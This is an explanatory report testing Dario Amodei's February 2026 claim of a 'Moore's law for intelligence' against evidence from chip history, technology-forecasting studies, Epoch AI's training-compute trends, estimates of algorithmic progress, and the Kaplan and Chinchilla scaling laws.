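# Dario Amodei's "Moore's law for intelligence" claim of February 2026 and the evidence for it

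## What Amodei said in New Delhi and what the claim requires

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. On 19 February 2026 he told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that AI had advanced exponentially for ten years, following "a sort of Moore's law for intelligence". He said AI models were only a small number of years from surpassing most humans at most cognitive tasks. Moore's law is the observation, dating from the 1960s, that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles roughly every two years.

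Amodei did not say how he was measuring intelligence, which is harder to quantify than the number of transistors on a chip. Other people have measured things that could serve as proxies, including the computing power that goes into AI models, the models' test scores and the length of the tasks they can finish. The dispute over his claim is about whether any of these is a fair measure of intelligence, and whether its growth can be used to predict when AI will overtake people.

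### The speech

The summit was the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023. TIME reported that the series started as a place for governments to coordinate action against threats from advanced AI. The New Delhi summit was much bigger, lasting six days and drawing hundreds of thousands of people. Amodei spoke in the inaugural session, and NDTV (2026) listed UN Secretary-General António Guterres and French President Emmanuel Macron among the other speakers.

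He had a little over five minutes and spent most of them on India: a new Anthropic office in Bengaluru, a partnership with the technology company Infosys, tests of Claude in Indian languages. The forecast is a single sentence of 58 words near the start. It contains four claims:

1. AI has been "on an exponential for the last 10 years".
2. This growth is part of "a sort of Moore's law for intelligence".
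3. We are "now well advanced on that curve".
4. There are "only a small number of years" before AI models surpass "the cognitive capabilities of most humans for most things".

The wording comes from machine transcripts of recordings, so it needs some checking. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026) has the sentence with a stutter and a stray full stop. Transcripts of CNBC-TV18's video *We Have Spent 3 Decades Building Business In India* (2026) and ET Digital's video *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) have the same words without the stutter. NDTV printed "to surpass" for "surpassing", which doesn't change the meaning. Rediff's *Anthropic CEO Highlights India's Key Role in AI Governance* (2026) moved "for most things" to the start of the next sentence, which would make the claim about surpassing most humans without qualification. But Rediff's own paraphrase keeps "at most tasks", and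 all three transcripts put "for most things" where the list above has it.

Amodei gave no unit, data or doubling time, and the closest he came to a date was "a small number". These omissions are understandable in a five-minute speech at an opening ceremony. But anyone testing the claim has to get the numbers elsewhere, and the answer depends heavily on which numbers they pick.

### What "exponential" means

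In mathematics, a quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in every equal period. Such growth can be slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" means "very fast". Savings that earn 2 percent a year grow exponentially, and they take 35 years to double.

The usual measure of the speed is the doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double. If the doubling time is T, then after a time t the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). Over ten years, the period Amodei named, a quantity with a doubling time of two years doubles five times and ends up 32 times as large. With a doubling time of seven months, it doubles a little over 17 times and ends up about 145,000 times as large. Amodei's first claim would be true in either case, because both quantities grow exponentially for ten years.

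Charts of such growth normally use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the gap between 1 and 10 is as wide as the gap between 10 and 100. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on this scale, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. If the line becomes less steep, the doubling time is getting longer. An ordinary chart can hide this slowdown because the raw numbers may still be rising by increasing amounts.

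A language model, the kind of system behind Claude or ChatGPT, starts as a huge collection of random numbers. Developers train it by adjusting those numbers, at first so that it gets better at predicting text. They then train recent models further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training uses. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring the finished model.

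When a developer doubles the compute used to train a model, the resulting gain in the model's ability still has to be measured. Training compute is an input and a benchmark score is an output, but they are easy to confuse because both go up and appear on similar-looking charts.

### Taking the sentence apart

A ten-year series has to begin in early 2016, when the most famous AI system was AlphaGo, a program that played the board game Go. OpenAI didn't publish GPT-1, the first of its GPT language models, until 2018. The series therefore has to measure something that a Go program and a modern chatbot both have. That favors inputs such as compute over most test scores, since AlphaGo couldn't take a law exam, for example.

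Amodei had described the curve at more length six days earlier, in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He said models had moved from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of PhD and professional work, with code already further along. This probably matches the experience of many people who used the models, but it only ranks the levels and doesn't measure the distance between them. It therefore doesn't show whether ability doubled or rose by equal amounts at each step, or whether "doubled" means anything here.

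Elsewhere in the same interview he used the word "exponential" for things that can be measured. He said the AI industry's computing capacity was growing roughly threefold a year (a doubling time of about seven and a half months) and Anthropic's revenue tenfold a year (about three and a half months). He told Patel that there is one fast exponential in what the models can do and another, downstream of it, in how the economy takes them up. His claim is about what the models can do, which is a problem because that has no unit, whereas economic uptake can be measured in dollars.

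The comparison with Moore's law also implies that progress is regular, though "a sort of" is a hedge and the analogy shouldn't be pressed too hard. Moore's law became famous because people could plan around it, since the doubling time stayed nearly the same for so long. Amodei is not obviously committed to a constant doubling time for AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026, he wrote that a simple continuation of the exponential "probably underestimates the likely rate of progress", because AI now writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on the next models. If that is right, the doubling time should be shrinking, and the line on the logarithmic chart should curve upward. AI would then reach the human threshold sooner, but the date would be harder to predict from past progress, because forecasters would need to know how quickly the doubling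 time is shrinking as well as what it is today.

The third claim, that we are "well advanced" on the curve, only makes sense relative to a level chosen for other reasons, because every stretch of an exponential looks the same once the axes are rescaled. The level Amodei has in mind is human ability, so his third claim is a looser version of his fourth.

### "Near the end of the exponential"

The same point clarifies a phrase that confused people. Saying that we are near the end of an exponential sounds like a forecast that growth is about to stop. In February 2026, skeptics were regularly announcing that AI had hit a wall, so some listeners could reasonably have heard the phrase as a concession.

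Amodei told Patel that the biggest surprise of the past three years was how few people saw "how close we are to the end of the exponential". He had just described models progressing from the level of a high school student to that of a professional, and by "the end" he meant the point where they match and then pass capable people. Patel understood him this way too. He contrasted Amodei's view with that of someone who expects a human-like agent by 2035, and asked why Amodei thought it was one year away and not ten.

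Later in the conversation Amodei said that the exponential of the underlying technology "will continue as it has before", and that models would keep getting smarter even after they reach a "country of geniuses in a data center". He expects the value of further progress to decline eventually, because once AI has solved human biology, for example, harder mathematics may not matter much. He spoke of "distinguished points on the exponential", levels at which something important changes in the world, such as one country gaining the upper hand in cyberattacks. The end of the exponential is best read as one of those points.

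He also disagreed with the suggestion that the capabilities already exist and only adoption lags behind. "I don't believe we're basically at AGI", he said. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that can do the full range of things people can do. He added that if the country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know it.

### Which humans, and at what?

The fourth claim needs a threshold, and Amodei has used several.

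"Most humans for most things" is a lower bar than it sounds. Most humans cannot read an X-ray, translate from Tamil or find the bug in a payroll program, so a model that does each of these badly is still better at it than most people. On that literal reading, AI had arguably passed the bar for a good deal of written work before Amodei spoke. A more demanding reading compares the model with the people who do each thing for a living. His words allow either reading, but he probably meant something closer to the second, because he went on to warn of economic displacement, and a model displaces a radiologist only if it is about as good as one.

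The January essay sets a much higher standard, which Amodei calls "powerful AI". Such a system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and it carries out tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. It has no body, but it can control laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. Millions of copies work separately or together, at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

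In New Delhi he used the same phrase for a set of agents "more capable than most humans at most things" that can coordinate at superhuman speed. This is a much lower standard than his earlier description, because someone who is better than most people at most things is not necessarily a genius.

There are other versions within the January essay. One is AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything". Another, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) picked out for its readers, is AI "more capable than everyone". Side by side, with the time Amodei attached to each:

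| Level | Where he used it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| More capable than most humans at most things | New Delhi speech, February 2026 | "a small number of years" |
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, in millions of fast copies | January essay | possibly 1–2 years, possibly much longer |
| Better than humans at essentially everything | January essay | no more than a few years, if the exponential continues |
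| More capable than everyone | January essay, in a passage on jobs | possibly 1–2 years |

Amodei's dates don't get later as the level of ability rises, though one would expect them to. His date for the lowest level is the vaguest. Perhaps he was just being diplomatic in front of heads of government. Or perhaps he thinks AI is improving so fast that it will go from the level of an ordinary person to that of a Nobel laureate in a few months, so it hardly matters which he names. The second explanation includes a claim about where people fall on the scale, which needs its own evidence.

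The essay also includes a condition that the speech lacks. "If the exponential continues—which is not certain", Amodei wrote, it can't be more than a few years before AI is better than people at essentially everything. He offered the decade-long record as the reason to expect the exponential to continue. The essay states the argument better than the New Delhi speech, which did not separate the trend from the forecast.

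### What he has since built on it

Amodei relied on the forecast in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He argued that if AI's scaling laws (the measured relations between computing power and performance) held for only "a year or two longer", the country of geniuses would probably follow. He wrote that AI can go from an amusing toy to the full country of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to pass a law.

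Anthropic had until then mostly backed transparency laws, under which developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Now Amodei wanted "more serious and binding regulation", modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Qualified third parties would test every model above a set amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed.

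The case for acting early depends much more on when AI reaches the human threshold than on the general direction of progress. A legislature that needs three years to pass a law will be too late if the threshold is two years away, but if it is fifteen years away, the legislature has time to learn from what happens and write a better law.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", so that work on preventing the risks could keep up. One of his two reasons was that AI had sped up drastically since about the summer. That same month, he called the exponential growth a "warning sign" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a follow-up essay in November, proposed principles for legislation and listed steps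 Anthropic was taking voluntarily.

The September argument does not quite fit the February one. If progress sped up over the summer, a steady Moore's law does not describe at least the recent past. And if companies can decide to slow progress, its future rate depends partly on them. Neither point makes the forecast false, but anyone who extends the line from past data is assuming, among other things, that Amodei will not get the slowdown he is now asking for.

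### What the evidence has to show

It helps to write the forecast as arithmetic. Let C be the current level of AI on some scale, H the level of the human threshold on the same scale, and T the doubling time. If growth is exponential, the wait until AI reaches the threshold is

T × log₂(H ÷ C)

where log₂(H ÷ C) is simply the number of doublings between here and there. Suppose the threshold is a thousand times the current level, or about ten doublings. With a doubling time of seven months the wait is a bit under six years. With two years it is twenty.

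For this to work, C and H must be numbers in a stated unit, and ratios in that unit must be meaningful. Forty degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as twenty, because the scale's zero is arbitrary, and many test scores have the same problem. Computing operations and hours of work are safer units, but they may not measure intelligence.

The series also has to be long enough. Two years of data at a seven-month doubling time contain only three or four doublings, and over that span an exponential looks much like the early part of an S-curve, which rises just as steeply before it levels off. Amodei said ten years, so a series that begins in 2023 cannot by itself confirm his claim.

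The rate must also be steady or change predictably. In the example above, if the doubling time fell from seven months to four, the wait would drop from nearly six years to a little over three. The reliability of an extrapolation therefore depends heavily on whether the line is straight and how much the result changes when the first or last few points are left out.

Even a long, steady trend can end if whatever drives it runs out. Amodei accepts this for some of the inputs. He told Patel that computing capacity grows about threefold a year, while even an economy transformed by AI might grow by 10 to 20 percent, so the size of the economy eventually limits compute. The forecast depends on whether that limit comes before or after the threshold.

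Last, the claim requires knowing where H is. This requirement is the easiest to overlook because a chart of AI progress can look complete without it, but even a very clean trend can't show when AI will reach H if H is undefined. Suppose that, on the right scale, the Nobel laureate of the January essay sits ten times higher than the ordinary person of the New Delhi speech. Moving H from the ordinary person to the laureate would add about 23 months to the wait at a seven-month doubling time. At a two-year doubling time, it would add more than six and a half years, which is already a stretch for "a small number".

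## Historical records: Moore's law and ten years of AI computing power

Moore's law is the best-known technology trend that people extended for decades and mostly got right. AI's closest equivalent is the record of how much computing power developers use to train their models. That record has a clear unit and covers more than ten years, so it avoids two of the problems with Amodei's claim. How much it supports the claim depends on what has driven the growth and whether that can continue, and the history of chips is a useful guide.

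### What Moore counted

In 1965 Gordon Moore ran the research laboratories of Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chipmaker. A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon that carries many transistors and other electronic components. Putting more components on a chip makes each one cheaper, because the cost of the silicon and packaging is spread over more of them. But a larger circuit is also more likely to contain a fatal defect, and beyond a certain size the rejected chips push the cost per component back up. At any given time, therefore, there is a number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each one. Moore tracked this number in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965).

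In 1965, the cost per component was lowest for chips with about 50 components. Moore estimated that this number had been doubling every year and projected that it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He based this ten-year projection on only about six years of history.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, reported that the yearly doubling had continued as he had projected, for a total increase of about 65,000-fold since 1959. By then he had co-founded Intel. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines let engineers fit about 32 times as many components into the same area, which together explain a factor of about 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mostly ways of wasting less of the chip's surface.

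Moore expected chips to keep growing and lines to keep getting finer, but engineers had nearly run out of wasted surface to eliminate. He thought cleverness could add another factor of four at most, and concluded that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade. By his figures, the number of components had increased 65,000-fold, or 16 doublings, of which between six and seven came from cleverness. Without those, the number would have doubled about every 21 months, which is roughly in line with his forecast.

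This revision is a better precedent for AI forecasts than Moore's original straight-line projection, because he made it by asking which causes of the growth could continue.

### When chips stopped getting faster

The meaning of "Moore's law" changed over the years. The 1975 chart already left out the condition about cost and showed only the number of components on complex chips. Later, many people used the name to describe the speed of computers, which for a long time doubled about every 18 months.

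Chips became faster as their component counts rose because smaller circuits can run faster on the same power per unit of area, as Moore pointed out in 1965. Engineers now call this effect Dennard scaling. *Filament-free memristors for computing*, a paper on newer chip components, explains that shrinking a transistor reduced its voltage, current and switching time together, so a chip could run at a higher frequency without using more energy. This stopped working around 2006, partly because transistors had become so small that current leaked through them. Designers responded by putting several processors on each chip and running each more slowly.

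Transistor counts kept climbing after that, but clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes per second, rose very little. A forecast made in 2000 of 2015 clock speeds, based on Moore's law, would have been badly wrong even though Moore's law held. A forecast of AI's abilities based on computing power could fail the same way if the connection between the two weakens.

### Why it lasted

The main physical reason is that circuits had so much room to shrink. The lines on the first integrated circuits, in 1961, were about 25 micrometers wide, perhaps a third the width of a human hair. By 1975 they were down to 5 micrometers, and Moore noted that engineers were still far from any limit set by the size of atoms.

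Coordination between companies also helped make Moore's law regular. From the early 1990s the semiconductor industry published roadmaps that set out, years in advance, how small the features on a chip should be and which technical problems had to be solved. Makers of the machines that print circuits onto silicon could then have them ready when chip makers needed them, and each chip maker knew that its competitors were aiming for the same dates.

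Each doubling of the number of transistors on a chip came to require much more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues, adds up the research spending of Intel, Samsung, Texas Instruments and more than two dozen other companies, then divides it by the average wage of highly skilled workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or nearly 7 percent a year, while transistor counts kept doubling every two years. The increase depends on which spending is counted, but even the most conservative version gives a factor of 8.

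Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the study, disputed that this means ideas are getting harder to find. It calculated that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as the doubling at the start. If that takes 25 times as many researchers (the comment's figure), each researcher is adding far more density than before.

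How to describe the historical record depends on whether one counts doublings or transistors. A forecaster who extends a straight line on a logarithmic chart is counting doublings. The chip industry kept the doublings steady for over four decades by adding more researchers year after year.

### How well such trends extrapolate

Moore's law could be famous only because it happened to continue. To see how similar trends behave, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They tested forecasts by hindcasting, which means fitting a formula only to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next.

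They tried six formulas. One was a general version of Moore's law, in which the cost of a unit falls by the same percentage every year. Another was Wright's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Theodore Wright proposed it in 1936 for airplanes. Wright's law did best, but only narrowly, because production of most of these technologies was growing exponentially, which makes the two formulas predict nearly the same costs. A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), again found Wright's law only slightly ahead, and the two formulas' errors were usually similar in size and direction.

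The choice between them matters when production stops growing exponentially, because costs should then keep falling on schedule if they depend on the calendar, but fall more slowly if they depend on experience. Nagy and colleagues had few cases that could settle this, because production of the technologies in their data rarely fell much. The same problem arises with AI, whose abilities have risen while developers' use of computing power grew exponentially. A straight line against the calendar is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if that growth slowed.

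Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of such forecasts should be. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by an average amount (the drift) plus a random shock, and the shocks never wash out. Their forecast was very simple: start from the latest cost and extend the average yearly change of the past few years, normally five. They made more than 6,000 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. If costs really are a random walk of this kind, the average squared error grows in proportion to

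τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the estimate of the trend. The τ on its own comes from future shocks, which no amount of data can remove. The τ²/m comes from getting the trend slightly wrong. This grows quickly with distance but shrinks as the record gets longer.

The actual errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about double the predicted size because good and bad years tended to come in runs.

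The cost of transistors, for example, fell by about 39 percent a year in Farmer and Lafond's data. With ten years of past data, the formula implies that a five-year forecast of the cost is typically off by a factor of two or slightly more. Because the cost was falling so fast, an error of that size means reaching a given cost only one or two years earlier or later than forecast. For a ten-year forecast, the error in the date is two or three years. The costs of most of the other technologies fluctuated more relative to how fast they fell, so their dates would be less certain.

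This is fairly encouraging for Amodei's claim. If AI had a measure as good as cost per transistor, with as steady a record, a forecast that AI would reach the human threshold in five years could be off by a couple of years and "a small number of years" would still be accurate.

However, there are reasons to expect AI forecasts to do worse. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. That was reasonable for their purpose, but nobody forecasting AI knows in advance that it will keep improving. Even among the technologies they kept, progress more than 11 years ahead tended to be slightly slower than forecast. They also called the search for units that stay the same over time "a ubiquitous problem". The price of a television set, for example, doesn't reflect how much better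 televisions got, and this problem is much bigger for intelligence.

### The record for AI

Training compute has no such problem, because an arithmetic operation in 2016 is the same thing as an arithmetic operation in 2026. The research group Epoch AI estimates how much of it developers use, along with how much they pay. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a page last updated on 5 November, has these growth rates:

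| Input | Growth per year | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training frontier language models (the most capable at the time) | 5× | 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | not stated |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 2023 |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2024 |

Training compute that grows fivefold a year doubles every 5.2 months. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent interval of four to six times a year for the growth rate, which is narrow for this subject. Training compute has increased about 10,000-fold since 2020, which would have taken almost 27 years at the pace of Moore's law.

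The trend also covers the ten years in Amodei's claim. The writer Dror Poleg uses Epoch AI's database to chart the largest known training run each month from 2010 to August 2026, and the growth is still roughly exponential. This is the best evidence for the literal statement that AI has been "on an exponential for the last 10 years", if "AI" means the computing power that goes into it.

The record is weakest for the most recent period because the leading companies have mostly stopped disclosing how much compute they use. The largest training run known to Epoch AI is still the one for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. That run used about 5×10²⁶ operations. Larger runs may well have happened since, but outsiders can't measure them with much confidence. So the growth rate of five times a year is well supported for the early 2020s but is more of an extrapolation for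 the past year or so.

### Paying for more and paying less

Moore's law made each transistor cheaper, so a customer with the same budget could buy more of them every year. Most of the growth in AI training compute has instead come from spending more money. Costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, while chips have delivered 1.49 times as much compute per dollar each year. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 5.2-fold a year, which is close to the measured rate. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth and better value for about a quarter. These shares are rough because the periods in the table don't match exactly, but the difference between them is too large for the mismatch to explain.

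Bloom and colleagues found that the chip industry's research effort rose 18-fold in 43 years, which they considered a massive increase. At its current growth rate, the cost of training a frontier AI model rises 18-fold in about two years and four months. The two figures measure different kinds of spending, but both show how fast spending has to grow to sustain an exponential trend.

Compute is also only an input: more of it buys better performance, but not necessarily in proportion.

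The falling cost of reaching a given level of performance is a part of AI progress that resembles Moore's law more closely. Better chips lower this cost, and so do better training methods and data, which let developers get the same result with fewer operations.

### Effective compute

Researchers combine these gains into a single quantity called effective compute, which is the number of operations in a training run multiplied by the efficiency gain over older methods. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the compute, a developer who adopts it and keeps compute constant has tripled the effective compute.

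Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write its growth as a product of three yearly factors: investment, hardware efficiency, and progress in algorithms and data. Epoch AI's figures supply 3.5 for investment and 1.49 for hardware. Suppose that the factor for algorithms and data is 3. Then effective compute grows by

3.5 × 1.49 × 3 ≈ 16

times a year, and doubles about every three months. Three years of this would multiply it by nearly 4,000.

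The factor of 3 is the uncertain part. The table below shows the results for other values, and the results if spending on training stops growing while chips and methods continue to improve.

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Growth in effective compute, spending still rising | Doubling time | Growth in effective compute, spending flat | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 10× | 3.5 months | 3× | 7.6 months |
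| 3× | 16× | 3.0 months | 4.5× | 5.6 months |
| 10× | 52× | 2.1 months | 15× | 3.1 months |
| 50× | 261× | 1.5 months | 75× | 1.9 months |

The range from 2 to 50 is the 80 percent interval in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which has a best guess of 10. Its author adds that his answer might change for trivial reasons.

### The dispute over algorithms

Several estimates put algorithmic progress at about three or four times a year. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a gain of a little under three times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, also arrived at about three, starting from the falling price of running AI models. They looked only at openly available models, to exclude price cuts due to competition, and divided out the falling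 price of hardware. In 2025, Amodei guessed about four times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

The agreement between these numbers is weaker evidence than it seems, because they refer to different things and Amodei's was a guess. A method that makes a finished model cheaper to run doesn't necessarily make models cheaper to train.

Other methods give much higher estimates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at models that reached a given level of performance with less training compute than any earlier model. It fitted a trend at each level and averaged the trends, using weights the author chose by judgment, to get about 60 times a year.

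The "catch-up" qualification matters because a developer can train a small model on a larger one's output (distillation) and get much of the larger model's ability very cheaply. This helps followers far more than the leader, who has no larger model to copy. Amodei's forecast is about when the best models will pass most humans, so a very fast catch-up rate brings that date forward by much less than a factor of 60 in the formula would suggest.

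Sparse data also make the estimates unstable. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth as much training compute by Epoch AI's estimate. Extrapolating from those two models gives an implausible efficiency improvement, by a factor of more than 200 million a year. Serious estimates have used lines fitted to only a few more points.

People disagree more deeply about where the gains come from. One view is that researchers steadily invent better methods. Another is that most of the gain comes from better training data, on which companies now spend billions of dollars. A third possibility is that a few inventions become more valuable as training runs get larger. Epoch AI describes an experiment by Gundlach and colleagues that supports this third possibility. It compared the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older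 design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in runs of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. If these trends held up to 10²³ operations, about the size of a large modern run in the study, a modern Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

That extrapolation goes five orders of magnitude beyond the largest experiment, so the 20,000 figure deserves little trust. The direction of the effect is more believable. If some inventions help more at larger scale, part of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from spending more on compute. The factors in the formula would then not be independent, and the table's columns for flat spending would be too optimistic.

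### Money, power and chips

Spending on AI can't keep growing at its recent rate for very long. In May, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1 percent of world output. OpenAI had been increasing its computing power about fourfold a year while the world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled, which it could do by taking a larger share. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's AI compute and quadrupled it every year while the total tripled, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and over 80 percent after five.

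From then on, they could grow only as fast as the total. To keep up fourfold growth, the world would have to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, starting from roughly $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically.

The companies had not reached this limit by November. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

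Demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By May 2026 the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30 percent since the start of the year. Electricity and construction also limit growth, since a data center that draws a gigawatt (enough for about a million American homes) takes around two years to build. The largest data center that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. Epoch expects Meta to have a site equivalent to 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That would be about two and a half times as much computing power some 14 months later, so single sites are growing more slowly than training compute has. Developers can get around this limit by spreading a training run over several sites, though this makes the run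 more complex.

The length of frontier training runs has also grown by about 1.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. On current trends, the longest runs will reach that length around 2027. If run lengths then stop growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute will fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6, and its doubling time will rise from 5.2 months to 6.5.

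Epoch AI's report *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, concluded that developers could probably overcome limits on compute, power and data through 2030, according to Epoch AI's *2025 impact report* (2026). The May analysis is more pessimistic about money, but it doesn't predict that progress will stop either. Even if capital spending stopped rising, companies would keep adding to their stock of chips, each new generation of chips would be better, and researchers could keep improving their methods.

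The uncertainty about algorithms matters most here. If methods and data improve tenfold a year, effective compute would grow almost as fast with flat spending as with today's rising spending and a threefold improvement. As one piece of evidence that efficiency could make up for flat spending, Epoch AI mentions that models improved over roughly the past year without much growth in training compute, which it suspects was due to better data. At the more cautious estimate of threefold improvement, flat spending would lengthen the doubling time of effective compute from 3.0 months to 5.6. Any level of AI that depends on effective compute would then take nearly twice as long to reach, and longer still if smaller increases in scale also slowed progress in methods.

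## Training experiments that relate performance to computing power

Researchers study how performance changes with computing power by training many models that differ in size or in the amount of text they learn from, measuring how well each one performs, and fitting a curve to the results. A formula that fits well is called a scaling law. These experiments are the most carefully controlled evidence on Amodei's claim, and he co-authored the best-known early study.

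The usual measure of performance is loss. Given a passage of text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it assigned probability p to the token that actually comes next, the loss on that token is −ln p. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 0.69 for one half, and 4.6 for one in a hundred. Researchers average the loss over a large amount of text that the model did not see in training.

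### The first scaling laws

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained Transformers with from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They used 22 million to 23 billion tokens of text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Most of the team, including Amodei, worked at OpenAI at the time. His listed contribution was "guidance throughout the project".

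Loss fell smoothly as compute rose by a factor of 100 million, following a power law with an exponent of about 0.050. Ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent from any starting point, and halving the loss would take about a million times the compute. The shape of a model, such as whether it had many narrow layers or a few wide ones, had little effect on the loss as long as its total size stayed the same.

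Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign that the curve was leveling off, but they knew it eventually had to, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. Their formulas also contradicted each other beyond about 9×10²³ operations, where the predicted loss was lower than the amount of training text should have allowed. They expected the law to fail at or before that point, though they thought their estimate of it could be off by a factor of ten either way. Developers have since trained models with far more compute, including Grok 4, which used almost 600 times as much.

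The contradiction arose from Kaplan and colleagues' main mistake, which was to think that the amount of training text should grow very slowly as models got bigger.

### What Hoffmann and colleagues corrected

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one set of experiments they fixed nine compute budgets, from 6×10¹⁸ to 3×10²¹ operations. For each budget they trained models of different sizes and gave the smaller ones more text, so that every run used the same amount of compute. Very small and very large models both performed worse than those in between. As the budget grew, the best model size and the best amount of text grew at about the same rate.

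Kaplan and colleagues had advised a developer with ten times the compute to make the model 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. According to the new results, both should grow about 3.2 times. Part of the error came from the learning rate, which controls how much each step of training changes the model. Developers lower it gradually, and a model does best if the rate reaches its lowest value just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and treated measurements taken partway through long runs as the results of shorter ones. This underestimated how well short runs could perform and distorted the comparison between model size and amount of text.

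Hoffmann and colleagues then tested their advice. DeepMind's largest model, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They used the same amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60 percent. This is good evidence for the corrected law, although it is only one comparison at large scale.

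A curve can fit the data well and still lead to poor decisions. The power law in Kaplan's data held over an enormous range, yet for two years several companies followed the practical advice drawn from it and built models that were too big for the amount of text they were trained on.

### The price of halving the loss

A scaling law for compute is usually written

L = E + A·C^(−α)

where L is the loss and C is training compute. E is the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A sets the overall size of the part above the floor, called the reducible loss, and α sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows.

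Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a version with separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The exponents determine how much compute it takes to lower the loss. Halving the term with N takes 2^(1/0.34), or about 7.7 times as many parameters. Halving the term with D takes 2^(1/0.28), or about 11.9 times as much text. Compute is proportional to N times D, so halving both terms, and thus the reducible loss, takes 7.7 × 11.9 ≈ 91 times the compute. This corresponds to an α of about 0.154 in the simpler formula. Fogelson and colleagues also get roughly 90.

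For a model like Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. Ninety times the compute would lower the total to 1.81, a drop of about 6 percent. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that the reducible part is more meaningful than the total, and that even a small decrease in it could accompany a big improvement in what a model can do.

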